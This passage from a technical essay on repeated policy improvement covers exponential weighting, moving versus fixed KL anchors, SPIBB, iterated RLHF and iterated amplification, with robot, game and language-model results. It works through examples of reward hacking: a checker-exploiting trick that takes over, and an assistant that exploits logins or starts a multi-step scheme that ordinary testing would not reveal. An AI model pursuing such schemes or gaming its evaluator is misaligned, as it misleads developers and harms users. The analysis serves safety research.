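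*ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes RECAP's evaluator, which estimates the value of the mixed behavior in the data from human operators and several versions of the robot's policy. ALOE instead scores short sequences of actions by what should happen if the *current* policy continues. It uses the lowest estimate from several critics, which makes it cautious about unfamiliar actions, and then trains the policy with exponential weighting. Policies trained to copy 50 to 150 demonstrations per task succeeded in only 5% to 15% of attempts. The final policies succeeded in 80% of attempts at packing a phone, 59% at folding laundry, 87% at sorting products and 95% at assembling a phone kit.

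*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a prizewinning entry in a 2026 garment-folding competition that combined several improvement rules. Training examples were sampled with exponential weights, so that the best actions appeared up to 55 times as often as the worst. The policy also received a label for good actions, as in RECAP, and when it ran, the system chose the best of two or three proposed movements. The entry won the simulated round against 61 other teams with a success rate of 79.6%, 6.1 percentage points ahead of second place. The simulated demonstrations came from a script rather than people, so this result is only indirect evidence about improving on human behavior.

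The two systems with good-action labels used very different step strengths. Amin and colleagues found that strong guidance made the robot's movements too aggressive, so when they set the strength above 1, they mostly kept it between 1.5 and 2.5. Larchenko used an automatic search with an initial range of 0 to 2. The search repeatedly selected values near the top of the range, and the final settings were 7 to 9. The simulation counted only successful folds, which may explain why much stronger guidance worked there. A developer who tunes step strength by measured success alone could easily choose a setting that is too aggressive for a real robot.

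For the final on real robots, where the entry came second, Larchenko had no reward signal and removed the advantage weighting. The training data included 471 episodes in which the robot folded a garment and an operator took over when it began to fail. Larchenko gave the operator's corrections the highest weight and gave the robot's actions in the five seconds before each takeover progressively less, down to zero. The operator's decision to step in served as a crude evaluation of the robot's actions.

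### Separating one step from further training

The systems differ greatly in how many rounds of improvement they use and in what new data each round adds.

| System | Improvement rounds | Data added after the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Search in chess, Go and no-press Diplomacy | 1 | None |
| WebGPT, best of 64 | 1 | None |
| Diplodocus and Cicero | Many | Self-play |
| π∗0.6 | 1 on demonstrations, then 1 for espresso or 2 for T-shirts and boxes | Robot attempts, often with human corrections |
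| ALOE | 5 for phone packing, 3 for sorting, 3 for phone assembly | Robot attempts and human corrections |
| Garment folding, simulation | Roughly 300 | Simulated attempts, a few with human corrections |
| Garment folding, real robot | None with advantages | Human demonstrations and corrections |

The effect of a single improvement step is clearest in the search programs and WebGPT, because each comparison uses the same trained networks with and without the step. The effect is harder to isolate in the robot results. Amin and colleagues report that training on demonstrations alone with advantage labels helped, but the doubled output came from the later practice. Larchenko reports almost no tests that remove one component at a time, and for that reason presents the system as a case study.

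*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang et al., 2025) provides a cleaner comparison on real robots. The policies learned from fixed demonstrations by exponential weighting, and the critic could use sensors that the robot would not have when deployed. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up an object knowing only its own joint positions and where the object started. Imitating successful demonstrations worked in 41% of attempts. Exponential weighting raised this to 71% before any practice, and practice raised it to 89%. The critic was trained with IQL, whose value estimates assume better later actions than the demonstrators would take, so the exponential weighting stage is one round of policy improvement but not strictly a step based on Q^β.

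Hu and colleagues also trained robots to search cluttered furniture for a toy, which another policy then picked up. Here they used only fixed demonstrations. The table compares how often the toy was picked up, in percent.

| Task | In the demonstrations | Clone | Exponential weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf, pineapple | about 50 | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| Bookshelf, duck | about 50 | 16.7 | 44.4 |
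| Shelf and cabinet | 74 | 15.0 | 40.0 |
| Several pieces of furniture | 94 | 15.0 | 50.0 |

Exponential weighting at least doubled the clone's success rate on every task but never raised it to the rate in the demonstrations. The comparison with the demonstrations is rough because they may have differed in difficulty from the tests, but it suggests that most of the gain from a single improvement step can go toward making up for poor copying.

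Yang and colleagues' round-by-round results help separate the effect of the improvement rule from that of the new human data. They compared ALOE with AWR, DAgger, and their own version of RECAP. DAgger simply copies successful behavior from the growing dataset. The table shows percentage success rates on the phone assembly task.

| Method | Initial copy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
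| DAgger | 10 | 20 | 40 | 55 |
| RECAP | 10 | 55 | 50 | 70 |
| AWR | 10 | 60 | 55 | 80 |
| ALOE | 10 | 65 | 75 | 95 |

After one round, all three methods with an evaluator did far better than copying. Their results were too close to rank them at that stage, since even with 60 trials the standard error would be about 6 points. DAgger later rose to 55% without an evaluator, which shows how much new data can contribute on its own. One round does not always help this much. On phone packing, AWR and DAgger were still at 5% after two rounds, and ALOE was at 15%.

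People also supplied much of the early data. In phone assembly, human corrections fell from 81.2% of the frames at first to 6.0% by the end. The first round therefore mostly improved on human behavior, while later rounds increasingly improved on the robot's own.

Yang and colleagues want the critic to evaluate the current policy because a critic of mixed behavior can overrate actions that the robot can't follow through on, as with the narrow road that only the expert could drive. Their critic avoids this problem, but it also credits a plan for whatever the improved robot will do next, even if a person would have stopped. RECAP's evaluator shifts toward evaluating the robot's own behavior more gradually, as the robot's attempts make up more of its data.

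## What happens when the step is repeated

The robot teams repeated the improvement step because further rounds usually raised success rates. When the values are exact and the shifts are greedy, repeating the step is policy iteration, which ends in full optimization.

By the policy improvement theorem, no round lowers the value of any situation. A task with finitely many situations and actions has only finitely many policies that pick a single action in each situation, so the values must eventually stop rising. At that point, no action scores higher than what the policy already does. The values therefore satisfy Bellman's equation, and when γ is below 1, the optimal values are its only solution.

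The human policy affects how many rounds it takes to reach the optimum, but not the optimum itself, which depends only on the reward and the effects of each action. Two translators with opposite habits would therefore lead to assistants with the same final values. After k rounds, the assistant does at least as well as a planner that chooses the next k actions optimally and then follows the translator's policy.

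### A moving anchor

Developers usually penalize the distance a policy moves instead of taking greedy steps. When they repeat the step, they can measure that distance from the original human policy (a *fixed anchor*), which keeps every round close to that policy, or from the previous round's policy (a *moving anchor*), which keeps each round close only to the one before.

Let Q₀ be the human value function and Q₁ the value function of the once-improved policy π₁. Exponential weighting with a moving anchor gives

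π₁(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) exp(hQ₀(s, a))

π₂(a|s) ∝ π₁(a|s) exp(hQ₁(s, a))

Substituting the first line into the second multiplies the two exponentials, which adds their exponents. After k rounds,

πₖ(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) exp(h[Q₀(s, a) + Q₁(s, a) + … + Qₖ₋₁(s, a)])

*Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Yin and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula for a policy that starts by choosing evenly among all actions, so β drops out. When the starting policy is human, β appears once regardless of the number of rounds, while the sum of scores gains a term every round.

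The client's delivery question shows how quickly the scores take over. Suppose they stay at 0, 1 and 10, and h is 0.1.

| Round | Probability of the overnight promise | KL from the previous round | KL from the human policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6.6% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 33% | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 56% | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.004 | 4.5 |

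Each of the ten rounds moves the policy by at most about 0.11 nats, and the moves add up to less than half a nat, yet the final policy is 4.5 nats from the translator's. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, can be larger between the first and last policies than the sum of the steps between them. A developer who checked only the change in each round would therefore miss how far the policy had moved from the translator's.

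Five rounds at h = 0.1 give the same policy as one round at h = 0.5, because the scores in this example don't change. Each round multiplies an action's odds by the same factor, so even a very rare action can soon become likely if its score is high enough. At h = 0.1, if an action that people take once in a million decisions scores 10 more than every other action, its probability passes one half in round 14.

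Limits on the probability ratio compound too. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 starts each round from its own previous policy, the probability of the overnight promise rises from 1% to 10% to 100% in two rounds. After k rounds, the bound on expected harm is 1/qᵏ times the human level, so six rounds could make a one-in-a-million disaster certain.

An action with a probability of exactly zero under the human policy stays at zero, because each round only multiplies the existing probabilities. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find the same barrier in their model of reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. This barrier offers little protection in a language model, which gives almost every answer some probability.

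With a fixed reference policy, the overnight promise would stay at 2.6% in every round. In longer tasks, the scores change between rounds. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that repeating the step with a fixed reference policy converges to the best policy for the reward minus the KL penalty. That policy is penalized for differing from the translator, but it is optimized over the whole task.

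### When a longer plan appears

In the payment example with p = 0.01, the once-improved assistant answers the billing question, but it would exploit a login if it had one. Including that exploitation in the second evaluation raises the value of setting up from 0.1 to 10, so a greedy assistant asks for the login in round two. With exponential weighting, a moving anchor and h = 1, the probability of the whole plan rises from 0.05% under the translator to 2.1% after one round and 99.4% after two.

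A plan that needs more coordinated choices can take more rounds to appear. Suppose the last email in the five-email scheme gives a reward of 10, and each of the first four gives a reward of -0.2. Before each email, the assistant can drop the scheme and do ordinary work for a reward of 1. The translator would send each email with probability 0.01.

In round one, the fifth email is worth 10, so the assistant would send it. The fourth is worth

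−0.2 + 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.89

which is less than 1, so the assistant would still drop the scheme there. In round two, the fourth email is worth −0.2 + 10 = 9.8, because the improved assistant would go on to send the fifth. Each further round adds the email before, and the assistant starts the scheme in round five.

The first four rounds change only what the assistant would do partway through a scheme that it does not yet start. A developer who tested it on ordinary cases after each round would see no change until round five, when the assistant would carry out the whole scheme.

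The same argument works for n choices if the values are exact even in situations the current policy never reaches, each round is greedy and looks one action ahead, and each partial step loses value unless the assistant completes the rest. Exact greedy rounds fix the last decision first, then the one before it, so the best n-choice plan appears by round n. If sending the emails lost no value and dropping the scheme midway gained none, even a tiny chance of success would make continuing worthwhile, and the scheme would start in round two. A planner that looks several actions ahead would also find it sooner.

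With a learned critic, repeated steps may reach the scheme later or never. An assistant that never sends the first email gathers no data on what happens after the fifth. A small step strength also slows every change.

### Repeated steps in board games

Games provide the clearest evidence that repeated improvement can exceed human ability. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced *expert iteration*, in which a tree search finds better moves than a neural network would choose alone, and the network learns to imitate the search. The improved network guides the next search, and the cycle repeats.

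"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" applied the method to Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and used no human games. Guiding the search with a trained network let it win 97% of games against the unguided search. Doubling the unguided search's simulations instead gave it a win rate of only 56%. Later networks comfortably outperformed complete searches from earlier in training, so each round built on the gains from previous searches. The final system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 search iterations per move. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. The training curves suggested that the system was still improving.

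AlphaGo Zero, which its developers designed independently, used the same kind of loop to learn Go from scratch, with about 100,000 times as much computation. It outperformed the original AlphaGo. According to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), the related program AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi. Each round in these systems searches several moves ahead, so they find long plans in fewer rounds than they would with one-action steps like those in the email example.

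In *Dual Policy Iteration*, Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018) analyze why this works. They prove that the improvement in each round is at least the search's gain over the current network, plus whatever the new network adds beyond the search, minus a penalty that grows with how far the network may move in one round. When the system has to learn a model of the task, the model needs to be accurate mainly in situations the current policy reaches, so new data from each round is valuable.

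Like the backgammon experiment, AlphaGo Zero had close to ideal conditions, with an exact simulator and a reward that fully captured the goal. It also switched to a new version only after the new version beat the current one. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies expert iteration to language models, where it is often harder to find a complete measure of good reasoning.

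### Converging on the wrong objective

Suppose the overnight promise is truly worth −20, because the rushed translation would contain serious mistakes, but its measured reward is still 10. Repeating the step for ten rounds at h = 0.1 raises the measured average from 0.39 to 9.9 but lowers the true average from 0.09 to −19.9.

A critic can also mispredict the measured reward. Developers can distinguish this error from a flaw in the reward by running the policy. The critic was wrong if the policy earns less measured reward than predicted, whereas the reward is flawed if the policy earns what the critic predicted and people still object to the result.

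Repeated training can lead to a good outcome even when the reward is imperfect. Rad and colleagues study a checker that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. Let J be the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their analysis, repeated training drives the share of wrong answers the model gives toward zero if J is positive and toward 100% if J is negative. Noise that leaves J positive affects only how fast the model improves. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

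The moving-anchor formula gives a similar result. A right answer's expected score exceeds a wrong answer's by J, so each round adds hJ to the log-odds of a right answer. At h = 1, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% takes 5 rounds with a perfect checker and 22 rounds with one that accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

But J is an average over wrong answers, and repeating the step eventually makes the highest-scoring kind of answer the most common. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and the checker accepts 90% of them. It accepts 10% of ordinary wrong answers, but always accepts a wrong answer that uses a certain trick, which the model does once in 10,000 answers. J is about 0.8, and at h = 1 accuracy passes 99% within ten rounds. The trick still gains on the right answers by 0.1 in log-odds each round. It overtakes them after about 85 rounds and makes up about 99% of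 answers by round 130. The measured score rises throughout, so a developer who stopped at round 20 would have good evidence that training works and no sign that further training would eventually make nearly all the answers wrong.

### Whether the critic's errors average out

The sum in the moving-anchor formula equals k times the average of all the critics so far. If the critics' errors are independent across rounds, they partly cancel in that average, and after 16 rounds its typical error is a quarter of a single critic's. One large step of the same total strength would carry one critic's full error. *Leverage the Average* proves a performance bound in which errors average out instead of accumulating.

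Averaging helps only to the extent that the errors differ from round to round. Lazić and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the error in the running average shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. *StaQ* (2025) warns that real critics often start from the previous round's network and reuse much of the same data, so their errors are correlated. In simple environments where the exact values are known, the averaged error still fell below the latest critic's error as the rounds went on. Averaging can't remove an error that every round shares, such as an overrated square on the noisy wall of the grid, and later rounds exploit that error. It also can't correct a wrong reward, since a more accurate critic only makes convergence under that reward more reliable.

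Choi and colleagues tested chains of small steps on nine simulated locomotion datasets. They divided a total strength T equally among up to four policies, anchoring the first to the recorded actions and each later one to its predecessor. The table shows average scores over three ranges of T.

| Policies in the chain | T up to 1.5 | T from 1.5 to 10 | T from 10 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 |
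| 2 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 24.9 |
| 3 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 |

Dividing the strength made little difference when T was small but a large difference when T was moderate. But even the single policy had a critic that developers would call multi-step, because training kept updating the critic as the policy changed. The experiment therefore compares ways of dividing up a shift rather than one improvement step with several.

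The moving anchor may not explain the gain either. In a control experiment, Choi and colleagues anchored the three later policies to the first one instead of to their predecessors. On average, the moving anchor scored 0.73 points lower than this fixed anchor (uncertainty interval for the difference, −10.6 to 8.1). It scored 24.9 points higher on one hopper dataset and 32.8 lower on expert halfcheetah recordings. The gain might come from the first policy in a chain, which takes a smaller step and also supplies the actions used to train the critic. The critic then evaluates fewer unfamiliar actions, whatever the later policies do.

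With exponential weighting and an IQL critic, single policies trained on expert hopper and halfcheetah data kept high scores at T = 1.5, but longer chains collapsed. In two halfcheetah training runs examined more closely, the second policy already scored poorly. Later policies recovered when they were anchored to the first policy, but kept getting worse when each was anchored to its predecessor. An expert leaves little room for improvement, so another step may be more likely to exploit errors than to make real gains. Anchoring each policy to its predecessor then keeps the next one close to the mistake.

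Choi and colleagues also prove that two steps can reach policies that no single step can. In their example, the policy is a pair of numbers starting at (1, 1), and two steps take it to (1/4, 1/9). A single step strong enough to bring the first number to 1/4 brings the second only to 1/7. The proof uses a fixed critic and a squared-distance penalty, and it doesn't show that the new policies are better. With exponential weighting and fixed scores, repeated steps are equivalent to one stronger step, so they reach no new policies.

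### Repeated rounds with new human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model learned from people's comparisons of its answers. Iterated RLHF repeats this process with new comparisons of the latest model's answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter model, using a much larger "gold" reward model instead of people to compare the answers.

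In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting policy. By the fourth round, new comparisons had made the learned reward model much more accurate, and the gold score stayed positive even far from the starting policy. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Most of the benefit came within three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

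Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the last model, the KL divergence compounded, and the model couldn't recover from overoptimization in the second round. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting partway between the old and new models gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover.

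This is good evidence that new feedback reduces the evaluator's errors, and that errors already built into a policy are hard to undo. We can learn little from it about a wrong objective, because the gold model defined what counted as good. If real people shared a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, each new set of comparisons would repeat it.

Restarting also throws away progress, and a fixed anchor can eventually stop further progress. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA on problems with automatic checkers. As the model moved away from its reference, the KL penalty increasingly dominated training and the updates shrank. They replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model whenever progress stalled or validation scores fell, so the anchor moved occasionally.

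Training continued through eight successive runs. Average scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in math, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles, though part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format. Programming scores fell sharply when the first run was extended without a reset, and training recovered after the reset. The resets also restarted the optimizer, and some coincided with changes to the data, the rewards or the number of attempts per problem, so it isn't clear how much the new reference contributed. In the third run, the model began repeating its answers without stopping, so the researchers had to add a penalty for that.

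Some newer methods move the anchor continually. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* measures each update from the recent version of the model that generated the training data, and keeps no separate reference model. Its penalty limits how far the model moves from that version, but the model can keep moving further from the original.

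## Ways to keep repeated improvement bounded

A developer who wants the gains from several rounds of improvement needs a limit that still holds after the last round. The proposed safeguards limit different things, and with most of them, repeated rounds can still cause harm.

### Keeping the original anchor

With exponential weighting and a fixed anchor, every round starts again from the human policy:

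πₖ(a|s) = β(a|s) exp(hQₖ₋₁(s, a)) / Zₖ(s)

Only the latest scores appear, so they don't add up over rounds as they do with a moving anchor. The limit on the probability ratio for a single round of exponential weighting therefore holds in every round:

πₖ(a|s)/β(a|s) ≤ exp(h × range of scores)

In the client's delivery question at h = 0.1, the limit is 2.72, even after a thousand rounds.

The range has to cover the critic's scores in every round, and those scores can spread out as the policy improves. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, values can range from 0 to 100, which raises the limit at h = 0.1 to about 22,000. A developer can clip the scores to a narrower range, but the assistant then ignores real differences outside it.

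In the payment example, the result depends heavily on h. At h = 0.1, with p at 0.01, the probability of asking for a login and exploiting it settles at 0.12%, compared with 0.05% for the translator. At h = 1, the probability reaches 99.3% in the second round, almost the same as with a moving anchor. The anchor is still the translator's policy, but the penalty for leaving it is too small to prevent this increase.

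Ratios still multiply across decisions, so the limit for a run of T decisions is exp(h × range × T). With a limit of 2.72 per decision, 20 decisions could make a sequence 485 million times as likely. A scheme the translator would complete once in a billion attempts could then happen almost half the time. To keep the limit for the whole run at 2.72, the developer would have to divide h by 20. The probability of the overnight promise could then rise from 1% to only about 1.05%.

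In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) tested a fixed anchor on language models with about 7 billion parameters. Their method repeatedly samples a batch of answers, keeps the one a reward model scores highest, and trains the model to imitate it, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty lowered reward somewhat but greatly reduced reward hacking, which they measured by how similar the model's outputs became to one another. But the penalty is KL(original‖new), which barely increases when a model adds rare new behavior, so the ratio bound above doesn't apply to it.

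### Staying within the support

A developer can instead let the anchor move but restrict the policy to actions the demonstrator sometimes takes. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduce one such method, STR, in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, STR imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high advantages and those the current policy already favors. If an error gives some probability to an action the demonstrator never takes, the next round tends to remove that probability because the action never appears in the training data.

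With exact values, every round provably improves the policy until it reaches the best policy within the support. In the delivery question, that policy always promises overnight work. The assistant could end up always taking an action that people take once in a million decisions. The restriction limits which actions the assistant can take, but after repeated rounds it no longer keeps their frequencies close to human ones.

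Mao and colleagues can limit how much measured reward a single round might lose, even with an imperfect critic. The table gives their total scores on 15 simulated locomotion datasets and six Ant Maze datasets.

| Method | Anchor | Critic plans beyond one step? | Locomotion | Ant Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | – | – | 784.2 | 123.6 |
| One step | Human policy | No | 1,041.2 | 112.6 |
| AWAC | Human policy | Yes | 975.6 | 132.2 |
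| IQL | Human policy | Yes | 1,033.1 | 392.4 |
| STR | Previous policy, within support | Yes | 1,162.2 | 430.2 |

STR did best on both, but IQL came close in the mazes while weighting the human policy only once, so updating the anchor probably added little there. These tasks also can't show the effects of a wrong reward, because policies are trained and scored on the same reward.

Some guarantees described as "safe" limit only the change in each round. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove that staying within a neighborhood of the *current* policy ensures steady improvement for systems that learn by practice. But the neighborhood moves with the policy, so the theorem doesn't limit the final distance from a human starting point. Abdolmaleki and colleagues similarly note that their KL limit slows the policy's collapse onto the best-scored action it has tried but doesn't prevent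 it.

### A budget for all the rounds

A total budget lets the anchor move but limits the sum of its movements. It works only for measures where the final distance from the starting point can't exceed that sum. KL divergence doesn't meet this condition, since the ten small moves in the previous section ended much farther from the translator than their sum. The logarithm of the largest probability ratio does, because ratios multiply from round to round and so their logarithms add. If a developer allows a total ratio of 10, and each round can at most double an action's probability, the budget allows three rounds.

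With exponential weighting, the developer can limit the total step strength across rounds. If the strengths sum to H, the total ratio is at most exp(H × range of scores). Halving the strength h each round, starting from 0.1, keeps H below 0.2 no matter how many rounds are run. The probability of the overnight promise would then never exceed 6.6%, compared with 99% after ten rounds at a constant 0.1.

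This calculation assumes that training follows the formula. Choi and colleagues, who divided a total strength among chains of up to four policies, warn that the total doesn't measure how far the actions move. In one test, the first policy in a four-policy chain stayed closer to the recorded actions than a single policy with the same total strength, but the last policy moved farther away. A developer therefore also has to compare the final policy with the recorded human actions.

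### High-confidence safe improvement

Another group of methods limits the chance that a new policy does worse than the old one. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states the goal for an improved policy π and a starting situation s₀:

Pr(V^π(s₀) ≥ V^β(s₀) − ζ) > 1 − δ

If ζ is 1 and δ is 0.05, for example, the developer can be more than 95% confident that the new policy's expected return is at most 1 below the human's.

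Full optimization can meet this goal if the record is large enough, but the known guarantee requires a very large one. For a grid with 25 squares and four moves, with γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, it requires about two million examples of every move in every square. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) relaxes this condition. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the human probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the best-scored action with enough examples. SPIBB then re-evaluates the new policy and repeats the process until the policy stops changing.

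In the delivery question, the record contains only 10 overnight promises. With a threshold of 50, SPIBB keeps the rate of overnight promises at 1% and offers an early finish the other 99% of the time, but with a threshold of 5, it always promises overnight work.

SPIBB also limits long plans, even when improvement is repeated, because plans can grow only through steps that the record covers well. Suppose the record contains too few cases of exploiting a login to pass the threshold. The assistant then keeps exploiting logins with the translator's probability of 0.01 in every round, so asking for a login is never worth more than 0.1.

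Laroche and colleagues repeated their tests 100,000 times with new datasets. On randomly generated tasks, SPIBB outperformed existing methods on average and in the worst 1% of runs. A variant that lets rarely recorded actions lose probability, but not gain it, was even safer in the experiments, although it lacks the original method's guarantee. In practice, developers usually set the threshold far below what the theorem needs for a useful bound, so the experiments support the method better than the proof does.

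The guarantee covers only measured reward. If an office's record contains a thousand padded invoices and the reward counts money received, SPIBB can rate padding every invoice as an improvement with high confidence. More data makes this worse, because more harmful actions pass the threshold. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a separate *shield* that removes actions likely to lead to unsafe situations. Shielded improvement did better than the unshielded version both on average and in the worst cases, particularly with little data. But someone has to specify which situations are unsafe, and for an email assistant that may be as hard as writing a correct reward.

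### New human input between rounds

People can judge what the improved assistant does and retrain the evaluator before the next round. This corrects the errors the last policy exploited and limits the evaluator's errors in the situations people examine, but the next policy can still exploit others. In the iterated RLHF experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the learned evaluator's scores diverged from the gold model's again in every round, once the policy had moved well beyond the answers in the latest comparisons.

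Increasing the evaluator's size from 70 million to 160 million parameters also helped, especially when training combined the evaluators from all the rounds by averaging their scores or using the lowest. By the fourth round, these combinations did almost as well as pooling all the comparisons.

Restarting each round from the original model removed the previous round's mistakes, but it didn't keep the policy close to that model or limit the size of new mistakes. The KL penalty was 0.0001 per nat (h = 10,000), and a policy could move more than 200 nats within a round.

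New demonstrations go further because they show what a person would do in situations missing from the original record. An assistant that has started negotiating prices could hand some negotiations to the translator, whose replies would extend both β and Q^β to those cases. The robot teams collected corrections for much the same reason. With ALOE, though, people supplied less and less of the data as the robot improved. Operators who step in only when they see a failure also don't correct changes they haven't noticed. If the translator gradually adopts the assistant's habits, a new record of "human" behavior will include those habits.

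### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano's proposal, *iterated amplification*, makes the demonstrator more capable each round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines amplification as a person answering a question with access to the current model. In the version based on imitation, the model learns to copy the person's assisted answers, and the person uses the improved model in the next round.

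For example, the first model copies the translator. When a contract is too long to check in a day, the translator gives one section to each of several copies of the model and combines their reports. The next model learns to produce the combined report directly. If the translator consults two copies each time, and copying is perfect, the model imitates a group of three people after one round, seven after two, and 2,047 after ten.

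*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) compares amplification with the expert iteration used in board games. Amplification replaces the search with a person who directs copies of the model, and it has no external reward. The version based on imitation therefore has no score to hack. A version in which the assisted person rates the model's answers reintroduces an evaluator and the problems of optimizing against one.

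Supporters argue that oversight can grow with capability. The overseer in each round is a person helped by many copies of the previous model, and together they should understand more than the single model they are training. If that group has good aims and training preserves them, the new model also has good aims and can help oversee the next one, so nobody has to supervise a system far beyond their own ability. The argument holds only if training and delegation both preserve good aims, and if difficult work can be divided into parts that people and their assistants can handle.

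Yudkowsky objected in 2018 that imitation errors could undermine this argument. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but he asked how quickly that assurance disappears as copies become less exact. A slightly less intelligent copy might be fine, but one that merely passes for human gives no protection against harms a person can't detect, such as a program that solves a puzzle correctly while secretly transmitting data. Later models would copy groups made of these imperfect copies. If each of 2,047 contributions had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an undetected harmful error, about 19% of answers would contain at least one.

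He also argued that a group can do something none of its members understand. People who each follow simple instructions could together run a dangerous program, and their good intentions wouldn't affect what it did. His third worry was that accurately imitating a person may require a system more capable than that person, so developers would need a powerful and trustworthy AI before they could begin.

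Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible but said the plan doesn't depend on it. In Christiano's view, ordinary errors make a system less competent, while dangerous behavior comes from optimizing for the wrong goal. The aim is to start with weak systems that don't optimize for the wrong goal, combine them without introducing such optimization, and use the more capable group to inspect each new model, including its internal workings. Christiano also conceded that a group of well-meaning agents could carry out harmful optimization, and proposed experiments to test how well difficult thinking can be divided.

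This reply is persuasive about random mistakes, which copies can catch by checking one another's work, but less so about errors that all the copies share, which they would approve and pass on. Christiano said that the plan would probably fail if reliable inspection proved impossible. Experiments by Christiano and colleagues showed that the method can efficiently learn complex behavior in algorithmic tasks. Those tasks have definite right answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a person's values survive repeated copying.

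Amplification resembles a moving anchor in which each new anchor includes a person. It could keep every round close to what an assisted person would do, but by design it doesn't limit how far the final system moves from what an unassisted person would do.

### The incentive to continue

These safeguards work only if developers keep using them, and nothing in the method makes a developer stop after one round when another would raise performance. Oren and colleagues show that even a single improvement has no built-in limit. If the best improvement is defined as the one that gains the most, with no restrictions, then the best single improvement is to solve the entire task, so the developer has to set the restrictions.

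Experiments often give developers a reason to loosen these limits. When Choi and colleagues added a second small step of the same strength, the average score on nine locomotion datasets rose from 62.6 to 67.9. STR scored 12% more than one-step improvement on locomotion and almost four times as much in the mazes. Returns sometimes stop rising. At high total strengths, the last policy in the four-policy chains scored about the same as the first. But a developer who waits for returns to level off is relying on measured reward, which can keep rising while the real results get worse.

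A company could fix the number of rounds and the total step strength before training, and require a check for unmeasured harms before changing either. Competition would make such a rule hard to keep. Christiano argues that a safe method has to be nearly as capable and cheap as the unsafe alternatives, because otherwise developers will be pressured to use those. A fixed reference model is especially easy to abandon, since the developer only has to replace it, as the NVIDIA team did whenever progress stalled.
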